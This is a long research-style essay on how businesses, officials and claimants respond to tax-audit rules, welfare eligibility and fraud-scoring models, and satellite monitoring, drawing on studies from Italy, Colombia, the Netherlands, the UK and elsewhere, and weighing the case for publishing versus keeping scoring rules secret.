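Firms already knew the line before the reform, which widened the difference in audit risk between its two sides. Di Gregorio and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, each further widening raises revenue by less than the last. In the example above, a gap a quarter as wide would produce 31% of the extra revenue from bunching firms. So if widening an existing gap raised revenue, opening it must have raised revenue too. They conclude that the old published line worked better than a secret rule that gave everyone the same chance of an audit, even if the secret rule used more audits.

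The conditions are that audits are rare, that the reform did not increase scrutiny below the line too much relative to the protection above it, and that true revenues are spread out enough. For example, if true revenues follow a bell curve centred on the prediction, firms must typically hide less than one standard deviation of those revenues.

In a 2022 version of the paper, Di Gregorio and colleagues instead fitted a model of evasion to the amount of bunching in different places and sectors, then used it to calculate what firms would have declared without a published line. They estimated that disclosure raised declared revenue by 6.3% to 7.7%. Both methods show an increase, but both depend on the assumption that bunching firms would otherwise have behaved much like the firms above the line.

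### More revenue, less information

A published line can raise revenue while making declarations less informative. In the example, the firms between €54,000 and €60,000 would declare between €45,000 and €51,000 under a secret rule, and an office that knew each hid €9,000 could rank them perfectly. With a published line, they all declare €50,000. The office collects tax on an average of €2,000 more per firm, but it can no longer tell a firm that hides €4,000 from one that hides €10,000.

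The loss of information also affects retraining. Italian law required the agency to update each formula at least every three years, and its analysts fitted the new one to past declarations. Many of those declarations were copies of the old formula's predictions. If every firm declared exactly the revenue Gerico predicted, the next regression would fit perfectly, but analysts would learn nothing from it about true revenue. An analyst who judged the formula by how closely it matched declarations would think it was improving.

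Honest firms that earn less than predicted may also overstate their revenue to avoid an audit. A shop with a true revenue of €45,000 and an audit threshold of €50,000 can tell the truth and risk an audit, or declare an extra €5,000 and pay tax on it. Pulina models the Sector Studies this way in *A Case Study in Italy* and finds that taxpayers split into three groups. Some pay more than they owe, some comply and bear the cost of audits, and the rest evade without being audited. The tax agency would count the overpayments as better compliance. Di Gregorio and colleagues assume that nobody overpays, citing earlier evidence that overpayment is rare in Italy.

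### Did firms lower the line?

A firm could also reach its line by lowering it. Santoro gives the example of a restaurant, whose predicted revenue depends partly on its number of tables. The owner can easily leave out a few tables, but an inspector would notice if half the dining room were missing from the form. The owner has less reason to report tables and floor space accurately than costs, because leaving out a cost also means losing its tax deduction.

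The early results suggest that many firms did this. Among about 1.5 million firms that the system had covered from the start, the share below the line fell from 51% in 1998 to 40% in 2001. Over those three years, their average prediction rose by less than 2%, from €125,529 to €127,715, which was less than inflation. The predictions would have kept pace with the economy if the share had fallen only because firms declared more. Santoro cites an analysis by Pisani, who concluded that the business cycle could not explain the slow rise, and reports that many tax practitioners admitted to having "played with Gerico". Until 2004 the agency hardly ever checked whether the reported inputs were true.

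Santoro's model shows how tougher enforcement can lead firms to declare less revenue in this situation. In a simulation, a property firm has 1,000 square metres to let and expects a heavy penalty if audited for low revenue. Its predicted revenue would be €7,040 if it reported its inputs truthfully. When inputs are hard to hide, a greater fear of such audits raises its declared revenue from €4,042 to €5,270. When they are easy to hide, the same fear lowers it from €3,193 to €1,974, because the firm declares a larger share of its predicted revenue but hides enough inputs to reduce the prediction by proportionally more. These figures depend on assumed costs, so they show only that the effect is possible.

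Ferrara, Campagna and Atella likewise warn in *Disentangling Tax Evasion from Inefficiency in Firms Tax Declaration* that firms could adjust both revenue and costs until they met the known line. Di Gregorio and colleagues see an advantage in how the formula treats costs. A firm that inflates its costs to cancel out higher revenue also raises its predicted revenue, and so the amount it must declare. After the 2011 reform, reported costs rose by about 2% in the first year and 21% by the sixth, but profits rose too. The link between costs and the line probably helped, though it protects only against inflated costs that the formula uses, not against missing tables.

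The agency eventually began to target false inputs. In 2007 it wrote to firms with suspicious reports and warned them that a thorough audit would be far more likely if the anomaly appeared again. Fiorio, Iacus and Santoro (2013), in *Taxpaying response of small firms to an increased probability of audit*, compared about 50,000 firms that got a letter with 95,000 similar firms that didn't. They estimate that the campaign raised about €140 million after costs.

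A second round of letters in 2009 went to taxpayers suspected of inflating certain costs that reduced their tax without raising their audit risk. *Evidence-Based Threat-of-Audit Letters* reports that they cut the costs mentioned in the letter, but their taxable income rose by much less. They had probably increased other costs they thought nobody was watching. In the published version, *Tax enforcement activities*, Fiorio and Santoro (2023) conclude that the targeted costs fell by more than the others rose, so the letters still increased taxable income. They suggest that an agency should track every line of the return after such a campaign, since the lines that change show where to look next.

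From tax year 2018, Italy replaced the Sector Studies with reliability indices, which give each business a mark from 1 to 10. High marks bring lighter enforcement and other benefits. Owners can still use software to see their mark before they file, and can still declare extra revenue to raise it. Because the rewards are spread over several marks, firms have less reason to cluster at a single threshold but more thresholds to aim for. According to Di Gregorio and colleagues, the reward regime inspired this overhaul, so their results are relevant to the new indices but do not test them.

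### A line that firms stay below

In Spain, a special unit monitors companies that report more than €6 million in revenue, and the economists Miguel Almunia and David Lopez-Rodriguez found in 2018 that companies cluster just below that threshold. Di Gregorio and colleagues point out that this kind of rule encourages businesses to report less revenue, while the Italian rule encouraged businesses with implausibly low revenue to report more.

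Spanish companies responded more strongly to the €6 million threshold in sectors where sales leave more of a paper trail. Extra monitoring is a greater threat to a company whose customers keep invoices than to one that sells for cash, because inspectors can check its books against those invoices. This suggests that extra monitoring and good records work best together. Since some of the companies just below €6 million belong above the threshold, their reported figures are a poor guide to the size of Spanish businesses.

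Italy's threshold was also harder to plan for. A Spanish company knows years ahead that the threshold is €6 million, so it can stay below it by turning down work, splitting in two or delaying an invoice until January. Bunching in Spain could therefore include both false reports and real changes to the business, which have an economic cost.

### Moving to what nobody checks

Third-party information lets an agency confront taxpayers with a specific figure. Ecuador's tax authority told firms that their reported revenue was lower than other records implied. Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal found in 2017 that the firms that amended their returns reported more revenue, often exactly the figure the authority had given them. But they also reported 96 cents of extra costs for each extra dollar of revenue. At a tax rate of 25%, a firm that added $10,000 of revenue would pay only about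 $100 more in tax.

Judged by a classifier that compared reported revenue with third-party records, this would have been a great success, because the mismatch disappeared. But the true costs of the earlier years could hardly have changed when the letter arrived. Some firms may have left out genuine costs before to make a return with low revenue look plausible, but either way the authority could learn little about profit from the match between revenue and records. Kleinberg and Raghavan's advice to look at combinations of features applies here, because a reliable revenue figure is much more useful if the authority can also check costs.

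Taxpayers can also avoid producing the records. A 2021 US law lowered the threshold for reporting by payment apps from more than $20,000 and 200 transactions a year to $600. The change was due to take effect in January 2022, and officials didn't announce a delay until most of that year's payments had been made. In *Out of Sight, Out of Tax?*, Basu, Even-Tov and colleagues (2026) followed the bank records of 26,445 small businesses from 2020 to August 2024 to see whether they moved their customers to Zelle, a bank-to-bank service that the law didn't cover.

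Zelle's share of these businesses' app receipts was 8.8 percentage points higher on average after January 2022 than before. Most of this increase had nothing to do with the law, since the share had already risen by 4.8 points between 2020 and 2021. Once the researchers allowed for a steady trend, the jump in January 2022 was only 0.5 points.

Differences between businesses are better evidence that some of the shift was deliberate. The increase was 1.6 points larger among businesses that had paid overdraft charges, which may have needed the money more, and 1 point larger among those that took a lot of cash. Businesses that used payroll software, whose finances are easier to see, shifted less, although this result could be due to chance. If businesses had adopted Zelle only because it was fashionable, those with modern office software would probably have adopted it sooner.

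The businesses whose Zelle share grew most also ended up with an estimated tax rate 1.1 percentage points lower than the others', against an average of 7.9%. The researchers call this an association, because a struggling business might both change how it takes payments and owe less tax. Jamie McGuire of the congressional Joint Committee on Taxation, who discussed the paper, noted that the old rule already covered businesses with over $20,000 in more than 200 transactions. The new law should not have affected these businesses, so McGuire suggested checking whether they moved to Zelle too. If they did, something other than the law was probably responsible for the shift.

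Overall, this is fairly weak evidence of a small response. But even a small response matters for a risk score if the businesses that drop out of the records are the ones with the most to hide.

### The case for secrecy

American law lets the IRS keep its rules for selecting returns secret. In the 1970s Philip and Susan Long used the Freedom of Information Act to request data from the random audits behind the DIF formula. The IRS refused. In 1979 a federal appeals court ruled in *Long v. IRS* that the agency might have to release the data once it had removed identifying details. The IRS feared that outsiders could use the data to work out the formula. In 1981 Congress changed the tax code so that no law requires the agency to disclose its standards for selecting returns, or the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement.

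Several of the findings support that fear, since people who know they are safe apparently take advantage of it. Some Italian firms that learned they were well above their line declared less afterwards. In an earlier case, firms declared more after losing protection from audits. Until 2005, small businesses that kept stricter accounts had a special status that made an audit unlikely. Italy abolished this status in 2006, and Santoro (2017), in *Do Small Businesses Respond to a Change in Tax Audit Rules?*, followed 71,000 businesses after the change. Reported profits and turnover rose among the businesses most likely to see it as a higher risk of audit. A working-paper version, *Do Small Businesses Respond to an Increase in the Probability of a Tax Audit?*, also reports that the declared value of stock rose among the affected businesses in general.

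The 2009 letters provide narrower support for secrecy. By naming the suspicious costs, the agency also told firms which costs it had not noticed. A general warning might have caused less shifting, but perhaps also a smaller response on the suspicious costs. The Kenyan experiment provides direct but uncertain evidence that secrecy can protect accuracy.

### The case for publishing

Secrecy works only if people can't guess the rule. Santoro and Fiorio, in *Taxpayer behaviour when audit rules are known*, mention that many American tax professionals claim to have recognised the main features of DIF. If they are right, the formula is secret mainly from people who can't afford their advice. In Frankel and Kartik's model, this kind of inequality in gaming damages accuracy most. Publishing the rule would at least let everyone know it, and honest people could see which records to keep.

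Publishing the rule can also help a small number of audits deter more evasion. Di Gregorio and colleagues draw on a 2006 argument that the economist Edward Lazear illustrated with speeding. If police have one patrol car for a hundred roads and keep its location secret, the risk on each road is too low to slow anybody down. If they announce which road they are watching, drivers slow down there and speed on the other 99, which is still an improvement. Secrecy is better when there are enough patrols to deter drivers everywhere. Tax agencies audit very few small businesses, so their position is like that of the police with one car.

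However, the Italian gains may have depended on secrecy about audits. The agency told firms where the line was, but for years it did not say how often it audited firms below it. Santoro and Fiorio put the true chance at about 4%, while tax consultants spread the idea that an audit was "automatic". Trade associations, which also advised their members on tax, had helped to design the system and so had reason to urge members to meet the line. In theory, a 4% chance of audit would deter almost nobody, so part of the extra revenue probably came from a mistaken belief. That revenue could disappear once firms noticed how few of their neighbours had been audited.

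The comparison behind the Italian result also favours publication. Di Gregorio and colleagues compare the published line with a secret rule that gives every firm the same chance of an audit, and they leave out the money that audits recover. A secret risk score can look the same as that rule to taxpayers, who don't know their own scores, while sending auditors to the returns with the most hidden income. Agencies rarely audit small traders, so the money left out is minor and the case for publishing a line is fairly strong, provided someone checks the inputs. An agency would have more to lose by telling large companies what it looks for, because a single audit of a large company can recover millions.

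## Welfare scoring: eligibility, fraud detection and what claimants do

Italy's tax agency showed businesses the threshold it applied to them. In the same period, Colombia's government explained the formula behind its poverty score to local officials, who collected the data and faced elections. Manipulation followed, and it is clearly visible in millions of records.

### Colombia's poverty score

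From 1994 to 2003, Colombian municipalities interviewed households in poorer neighbourhoods for a register called the Census of the Poor. A computer program turned each family's answers about housing, utilities, schooling, income and family members into a score from 0, the poorest, to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance and, later, other benefits. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the program, but the municipalities processed the answers.

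Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people in urban areas. In the early years they found no reliable jump in the number of people at the eligibility cutoff, a score of 47. Sometime after July 1997, the national planning agency explained the scoring formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, many more people scored just below the cutoff than just above it, and the gap widened until 2003.

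Neither the formula nor the economy explains the jump. There are about 16 billion possible sets of answers, and the number that produce each score does not change abruptly at 47. A recession in 1999 made more people poor, but that would not cause a jump at exactly 47 points. Camacho and Conover also applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had no benefits at stake, and found no jump.

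They roughly estimate that about 3 million people, in a country of about 40 million, got a false score. That is equal to a third of the number who should have qualified according to the surveys. If everyone who should have qualified did, about one in four of the people who qualified should not have. The false scores cost about 7% of the health and social security budget.

### Who changed the answers

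Some families probably lied, and Camacho and Conover mention stories of people hiding possessions or borrowing children for the interview. But several patterns suggest that people with access to the files were involved. The recorded scores mostly match the recorded answers, so in most municipalities whoever cheated must have changed the answers rather than the final score.

The researchers then looked for families whose answers nearly matched those of others in the same municipality and month. Where repetition was most common, they identified about 415,000 people, 97% of them below the line, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them scored 31, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry person had handled their interviews.

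A test for bunching would miss these people, because a score of 31 is far below the cutoff of 47. The test detects officials who move families just under the cutoff, for example from 49 to 46. An official who copies a poor family's answers thousands of times instead leaves thousands of identical sets of answers. The 415,000 are only about a seventh of the estimated 3 million, though, so the evidence about who changed the rest is indirect.

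Camacho and Conover model a mayor who can win votes by lowering scores. The share of people above the line whose scores the mayor lowers is

p = ψφRb(1 − F) / c.

Here b is what the benefits are worth to a person, R is what winning the election is worth to the mayor, F is the share of people already below the line, and c is the cost of cheating, including the risk of exposure. The terms ψ and φ are larger when voters' preferences are closer together, so that a favour changes more votes. Halving c doubles the amount of cheating. Knowing the scoring formula lowered c, because officials could see which answers to change. Before they knew it, mayors could win votes more easily by arranging interviews, since many people thought an interview was enough to qualify. The number of interviews rose sharply before the 1997 elections, but there were no obvious peaks around elections after 1998.

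The election results fit this account. In the six months before an election, the jump at 47 was about 0.18 standard deviations larger in municipalities where the previous election had been one standard deviation closer. Outside those six months, the closeness of the previous election made no difference. The jump was slightly smaller in municipalities with more community organisations or higher newspaper circulation. These correlations are modest, and mayors could not stand for immediate re-election, although their parties could gain from the votes.

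In 2003 Colombia introduced a new version with different questions and a secret formula, and the government restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. But Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Bottia, Cardona and Medina that documented manipulation by individuals under the new version. Families can guess that a possession might count against them without knowing the formula, as the Indonesian families did with televisions.

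In the formal models, people spend money or effort to fake their own features. In Colombia, one official with access to the files could change thousands of families' features with almost no extra effort. Giving less weight to answers that families can easily fake would not have solved this, because such an official can alter any answer. Independently re-interviewing a random sample of families would probably have worked better. The researchers add that some of the families who gained may have been in real need, in which case part of the problem was the formula.

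### How fraud scores differ

Agencies use eligibility scores to decide who gets a benefit and fraud scores to choose which claims staff will check. Claimants rarely know how a fraud score works, or even that they have one, so they usually can't aim for a particular score, as Colombian officials could with the eligibility cutoff of 47.

Many fraud scores also depend on features such as age, household or language, which people can't reasonably change. This limits gaming by real claimants, but as with the immutable features in models of improvement, it also means that nobody can lower their score by reporting more carefully. It does little to stop fraudsters who invent claimants, because they can choose whichever age attracts the least attention.

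Much of what these scores detect is error rather than fraud. Benefits often depend on rent, working hours and who lives in the household, so a claimant who reports a change late may receive too much money without meaning to. If staff train a score on all overpayments, it will tend to flag people whose circumstances change often. A late report and a forged tenancy agreement then both count as correct detections, although the threat of punishment is likely to prevent only the forgery.

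### SyRI and the Dutch court

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to link records from different public bodies and identify people or companies worth investigating for benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, it could draw on up to 17 broad categories of data, including work, tax, property, housing and past penalties. Officials did not individually notify people who were the subject of a risk report, but people could ask.

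In an earlier project that began in 2005, investigators looked for signs of fraud by comparing water consumption with the living arrangements of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. Very low consumption might mean that someone who claimed to live alone had moved in with a partner, but it might also mean that they were careful with water or often away. Anyone who knew about the check could have raised their recorded consumption by leaving a tap running.

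Between 2008 and 2014, joint investigation teams ran 160 projects, 22 of which used SyRI or its predecessors. Most of the 22 concentrated on particular neighbourhoods, as did several of the five projects that followed from 2015. This selective labelling limits what the results can show about fraud elsewhere.

In February 2020, The Hague District Court (2020) ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life because the use of the system was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The government had withheld the risk model and its indicators even from the court, arguing that people who knew them could adjust their behaviour. Human Rights Watch (2020) reported that the judges were not persuaded that this secrecy was necessary. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the Dutch organisations that brought the case. Rotterdam and some other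 cities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019.

The SyRI ruling was about the balance between privacy and fraud control, so it is not evidence that disclosure would have been harmless. But secrecy prevented outsiders from checking how accurate the system was or whether anyone had adapted to it.

### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam used a separate model for its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients from 2017 to 2021. In 2023, journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED published an analysis of the model and its training data. The model's 315 inputs included age, gender, Dutch-language skills and caseworkers' impressions of the person. The city had trained it on 12,707 past investigations, whose records did not distinguish deliberate fraud from honest mistakes.

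Journalists tested Rotterdam's welfare fraud model by changing one characteristic at a time and recalculating the score. This shows how being a woman or speaking Dutch poorly affected the score, but not how claimants would respond to being scored. The training data also had selective labels, meaning that outcomes were known only for claimants who had been investigated. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 after the city's auditors had warned about bias.

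Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model for choosing which new welfare applications to investigate. It used 15 features, including assets, past benefits and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender and nationality. In tests on past cases, it still wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, so the developers reweighted the training data. According to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The city abandoned it after it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often this time, and did no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating.

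The pilot was a better test than an analysis of old cases because the applications were new. There is little reason to think applicants caused the reversal by gaming the model. The trial lasted only about three months, and the new applicants probably differed from the people in the old investigations.

### France, Sweden and Denmark

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, gives each recipient household a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of overpayment. In 2023 the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net published the code of versions that the agency had used until 2018. Low income, unemployment and spending a large share of income on rent all raised the score. These features may predict overpayments well because people with unstable incomes have more changes to report. But tenants can't choose to pay less for the same home, and most would be worse off if they moved somewhere worse to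 lower their score. In 2024, a group of organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring.

Sweden's social insurance agency scored parents who claimed a benefit for staying at home with a sick child. A 2024 analysis by Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found that the score disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree. The agency refused to disclose the inputs, saying that disclosure could help people evade checks.

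Amnesty International reported in the same year that Denmark's benefits authority was using up to 60 models. One tries to predict which people claiming benefits as single parents or pensioners really have a partner, partly from unusual living arrangements. A couple who want to cheat can register at separate addresses. An honest grandmother who lives with three generations of her family may also look suspicious.

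The published accounts of these three systems mainly describe whom the scores select. They do not follow the same claimants before and after scoring, so they do not show whether scoring leads claimants to game the system or to improve their reporting.

### The UK's model for advances

New claimants of Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. In 2024–25, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) provided 1.4 million advances worth about £0.8 billion. A machine-learning model scores requests for fraud risk before payment. According to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, DWP trained the model on past claimant data and fraud referrals. Staff review high-scoring requests and decide whether to pay. DWP discloses that the inputs are "claim characteristics" but withholds most other technical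 details.

The department reports that the model is about three times as effective as a random control group at identifying fraud. One part of the comparison is well designed. Staff receive a mixture of high-risk and randomly chosen requests without a risk rating, and they don't know whether the model sent them. They are therefore less likely just to confirm its suspicions. But "three times" can describe very different results:

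| Refused in the random group | Refused among the model's referrals | Approved per 100 referrals |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 94 |
| 10% | 30% | 70 |
| 25% | 75% | 25 |

The department's record of the model gives only the ratio. It counts a referral as correct if staff refuse the payment, so a genuine claimant who couldn't produce a document in time might count as a fraudster. The median delay is one day longer for people approved by staff than for those approved automatically.

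The control group could also help the department find out how fraudsters respond. Suppose that 10% of all requests are fraudulent, and that the model refers a tenth of requests, of which 30% are fraudulent. Suppose this hit rate later falls to 15%. If half of the fraudsters the model used to catch have given up, fraud in the control group will fall too, from 10% to about 8.6%. If they have learned to look like ordinary claimants, it will stay at 10%. The department would need several thousand random checks before and after the change to detect such a small difference. It retrains the model after a significant fall in performance, but if fraudsters have given up, retraining could make the model give less weight to warning signs whose use still deters them.

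Estimates of total fraud are too imprecise to show whether the model has helped. DWP says the model helped to more than halve the estimated total, but the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) gives estimates of £20–85 million for 2021–22 and £0–60 million for 2024–25. These ranges overlap so much that fraud may not have fallen. The letter adds that DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure this fraud precisely.

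### When fraudsters resemble honest groups

In February 2024 an internal analysis found that the model selected people at different rates depending on their age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The later assessment in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) also compared how often staff refused payment after a referral. The model referred people under 35 more often than those aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were also more often correct. It also referred some other age groups more often, but those referrals were less often correct. The department decided to retrain the model.

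The model also referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff refused the two groups' referred requests at about the same rate. The IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, inspected confidential information and was satisfied that nationality was not a risk factor in the model (IMA, 2026). The model could still refer non-UK nationals more often if other features it uses as risk factors, perhaps a short history in UK records, are more common among them.

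DWP points out in its assessment that fraudsters misrepresent themselves, so their requests may share features with genuine requests from a particular group. Suppose a criminal ring submits 50 requests from invented 60-year-olds, and real 60-year-olds submit 950 genuine ones. A model that picks up the pattern will also flag genuine 60-year-olds. If the ring then switches to another age, those flags will be wrong even more often until the department retrains the model. This could explain the results for some age groups, but they would look the same if the model had been bad at judging those groups from the start.

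### Choosing which claims to review

The department also checks existing claims through Targeted Case Reviews, in which it asks claimants for evidence that their payments are correct. According to *Targeted Case Review*, a guide from the Welfare Benefits Unit, a review may find fraud, or only that the claimant is being paid too much or too little.

In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals proved correct, and how the results differed between groups. The government's reply of 22 October, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), said that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does not use such models to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. It gave none of these figures. Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit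 Reviews* (2026) reported that the DWP was testing an AI model to choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews, with staff making all the decisions.

Both statements can be true, because a review is not formally a fraud investigation and the advances model sends requests to staff, who decide what to do with them. But the October answer lists the reviews among the department's measures against fraud and error. Because of the narrow wording, Parliament learned nothing about the accuracy of either model. The department probably has some results it could publish, since earlier pilots had covered claims involving couples, self-employment, savings and housing.

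*DWP's Targeted Case Review*, by the charity Child Poverty Action Group, reports that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions expects about 30% of the claims it reviews to be incorrect throughout the life of the programme. The National Audit Office called this assumption conservative. A constant rate also makes little allowance for changes in claimants' behaviour. The rate should fall if reviews lead claimants to report changes in their circumstances sooner, or if staff review the most suspicious claims first and then run out of them. A better model should raise it. Because these effects can offset each other, a steady 30% could hide all three unless some claims are also reviewed at random for comparison.

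### When honest claimants withdraw

Fraud checks can harm honest claimants. In *Risky business*, Stevens describes people who lost their benefits for months after the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) flagged them as a high fraud risk. One MP had heard from 29 constituents with suspended Universal Credit payments. In Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026), a disabled woman blames repeated reviews for severe harm and says the department knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. Some people might give up a benefit they are entitled to after such an experience.

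Case reports can't show how many claimants withdraw. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), the first empirical study of the Targeted Case Review scheme, draws on interviews with 22 claimants who had been through a review. Such interviews can reveal problems that official figures miss, but a sample this small isn't designed to measure withdrawal, and it would leave out people who gave up before a review.

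Research on other obstacles to claiming suggests that fraud scores could drive many people away. Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li found in 2019 that when US Social Security offices closed, the number of people receiving disability benefits in the surrounding areas fell by 16%. But office closures make claiming harder for everyone, whereas a fraud score makes it harder mainly for people with certain features, so the study doesn't show how many would leave because of a score.

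Withdrawal can make a score look more accurate. Suppose a model selects 100 claims, 30 of them incorrect. If 20 claimants whose claims are correct give up when the letter arrives, staff complete 80 reviews and find 30 errors, so the hit rate rises from 30% to 37.5%. If staff also count the 20 abandoned claims as errors, it rises to 50%. The agency also saves money on all 20 claims, and might record the savings as a success against fraud.

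### Fraud rings that try again

Organised fraudsters have much more opportunity to learn than ordinary claimants do. In 2024 a London court sentenced five people for taking more than £50 million in Universal Credit through thousands of false claims. They used forged tenancy agreements, payslips and letters from employers and doctors. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, when the department rejected a claim, the gang kept trying until one succeeded.

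This is adaptation by trial and error, and fraudsters can do it without knowing the formula. Suppose that a check stops 70% of false claims. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, a fraudster who tries five times has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because staff may recognise a name or a forged document, but a fraud ring can change those. DWP lets people apply for an advance again after a refusal, which protects genuine claimants from mistaken decisions but also allows this kind of testing.

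The case shows that some fraudsters persist after a refusal, but not that they changed their claims in response to the machine-learning model, since they started years before the department introduced it. To find out whether they did, the department would have to compare the rejected claims with later ones from the same ring, including the model's scores for both.

### Shops that disguise transactions

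Shops can also defraud benefit programmes. In the US food-stamp programme, SNAP, people pay for groceries with a benefit card. Some shops illegally buy the benefits for cash, for example by charging $100 to the card and handing over $50. The Department of Agriculture searches card data for suspicious patterns, such as several large purchases in quick succession at a small shop.

A shop that wants to keep buying benefits can split the $100 into smaller amounts or spread the transactions over a day, which makes its card data look more normal. The data would look similar if the shop stopped buying benefits. Undercover visits could distinguish the two cases, but only if investigators also visited some shops with normal patterns.

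The department estimated this trade at about $1 billion a year, but GAO reported in 2018 that it could be as high as $4.7 billion, partly because it is unclear what share of a guilty shop's benefit sales is fraudulent. The estimate starts from shops that the department had reason to investigate, so it may also miss those that have learned to avoid suspicion. GAO's audit did not measure how many shops had changed their transactions to avoid detection. This would be easier to study among shops than among claimants, because each shop has thousands of dated transactions. Researchers could look for a sudden change in the size or timing of purchases after the department started checking for a new warning sign.

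### Would publishing a score let claimants game it?

In an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*, DWP refused to publish how its fraud algorithms worked or the results of its trials, because fraudsters could use the information. It had similar concerns about releasing its fairness analysis, according to Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*.

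The best evidence for keeping scoring formulas secret comes from Colombia, where scores clustered at the eligibility threshold within months of officials learning the formula. However, those officials could edit the files, and a qualifying score led directly to a benefit. The case for hiding a formula from people who control its inputs is strong, but Colombia doesn't show what ordinary claimants would do if they knew the weights in a fraud score.

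How claimants could respond would depend on the feature. If they learned that a model looked at savings, they could move money to a relative, but they could not change their age. A fraud ring that invents claimants could choose both the savings and the age to suit the model. Publishing exact weights therefore carries some risk even if most of the features are fixed for real people.

Information about performance is much less useful to a fraudster. Knowing that a model is more often wrong about some age groups might help a fraud ring choose an identity, but it doesn't show how to get a false claim past the check. DWP published such findings in July 2025 and kept using the model, so it evidently came to accept the risk.

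Secrecy is also least effective against persistent fraudsters. A fraud ring can submit many claims and see which succeed, while an honest claimant may learn only that a payment is late. Secret tax rules have a similar weakness because professional advisers can partly work them out.

The official argument therefore justifies withholding some details, but not everything that agencies have withheld. An agency could publish the types of data it uses, the hit rates for scored and random checks, and the error rates for different groups. It could show the weights and cut-offs to independent auditors in confidence, much as DWP showed classified information to the IMA. Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, chair of the Public Accounts Committee, said departments should be "upfront and transparent" about machine learning to keep public confidence (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*).

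### Measuring how claimants respond

Few studies measure how claimants respond to fraud scores. The European and UK evidence mostly covers who gets selected and what staff then decide, with almost nothing on whether claimants later report more accurately, disguise their circumstances or stop claiming.

To find out how claimants respond to a score, an agency could introduce it in some randomly chosen offices and keep the old checks in the others. It would then thoroughly check a random sample of all claims in both groups, and contact people who had withdrawn to see whether they were still eligible. The table shows how each response would change the results in the offices with the score, compared with the others.

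| Response | Number of claims | False claims in random checks | Eligible people who have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters disguise their claims | No change | No change | No change |
| Claimants report more accurately | Little change | Fewer | No change |
| Fraudsters leave | Fewer | Fewer | No change |
| Honest claimants leave | Fewer | Same number, larger share | More |

The first row looks like no response, so the agency would also need to keep the features from each claim. If the random checks find as much fraud as before but the fraudulent claims now have lower scores, people are gaming the model. Records of repeated applications from the same bank account, device or address could show whether fraud rings adjust their claims after each refusal.

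The agency would have to record honest mistakes separately from fraud, and underpayments separately from overpayments. Otherwise, better reporting by confused claimants could hide an increase in fraud. It would also have to keep paying people during the random checks, so that the checks did not drive eligible people away. The UK's test of a model for choosing reviews could provide much of this evidence if the department also reviewed a random group and followed the people who dropped out.

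## Automated detection in environmental and financial regulation

Welfare agencies rarely learn whether the claims they don't check are true. For forests and air pollution, satellites can provide some of the missing information, because they cover places and days that the regulator's own system leaves out. Researchers can therefore measure avoidance more directly than they can with taxes or benefits. Company filings have a similar advantage, since anyone can score an old filing by a new rule.

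Of the four systems in the table, only the last uses machine learning, and investors run it rather than a regulator.

| System | How it works | Type of rule | Cheap way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest alerts in Brazil | Technicians mark cleared areas in satellite images | Human judgement with a fixed minimum size | Clear smaller patches |
| Air monitors in the US | Staff sample the air on published dates | Fixed calendar and legal limits | Pollute less on those dates |
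| Air monitors in China | Instruments replace figures reported by cities | Automatic measurement | Before the change, report lower figures |
| Software that reads company filings | Programs score how negative the text is | Fixed word lists and, more recently, machine learning | Use different words |

### Clearings too small to trigger an alert

In 2004 Brazil launched DETER, a system that uses satellite images to alert the environmental authorities to forest clearing in the Amazon, most of which is illegal. *Essays in Public Economics* (Ferreira, 2022) explains that technicians produce the alerts with help from a model that estimates the land cover in each pixel. Until 2017 the original version issued alerts only for areas of at least 25 hectares, according to the Climate Policy Initiative (2021), a research organisation. A landowner who wanted to clear 100 hectares could therefore avoid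 an alert by clearing five separate patches of 20 hectares.

Clearing fell from over 27,000 square kilometres in 2004 to about 4,500 in 2012. The share of cleared area in patches under 25 hectares rose from less than a quarter in 2002 to more than half in the early 2010s, according to *Deforestation Scale and Farm Size* (Assunção, Gandour and colleagues, 2015). The area cleared in small patches probably fell too, but by less than the area in large ones, since a quarter of 27,000 is 6,750 and 60% of 4,500 is 2,700.

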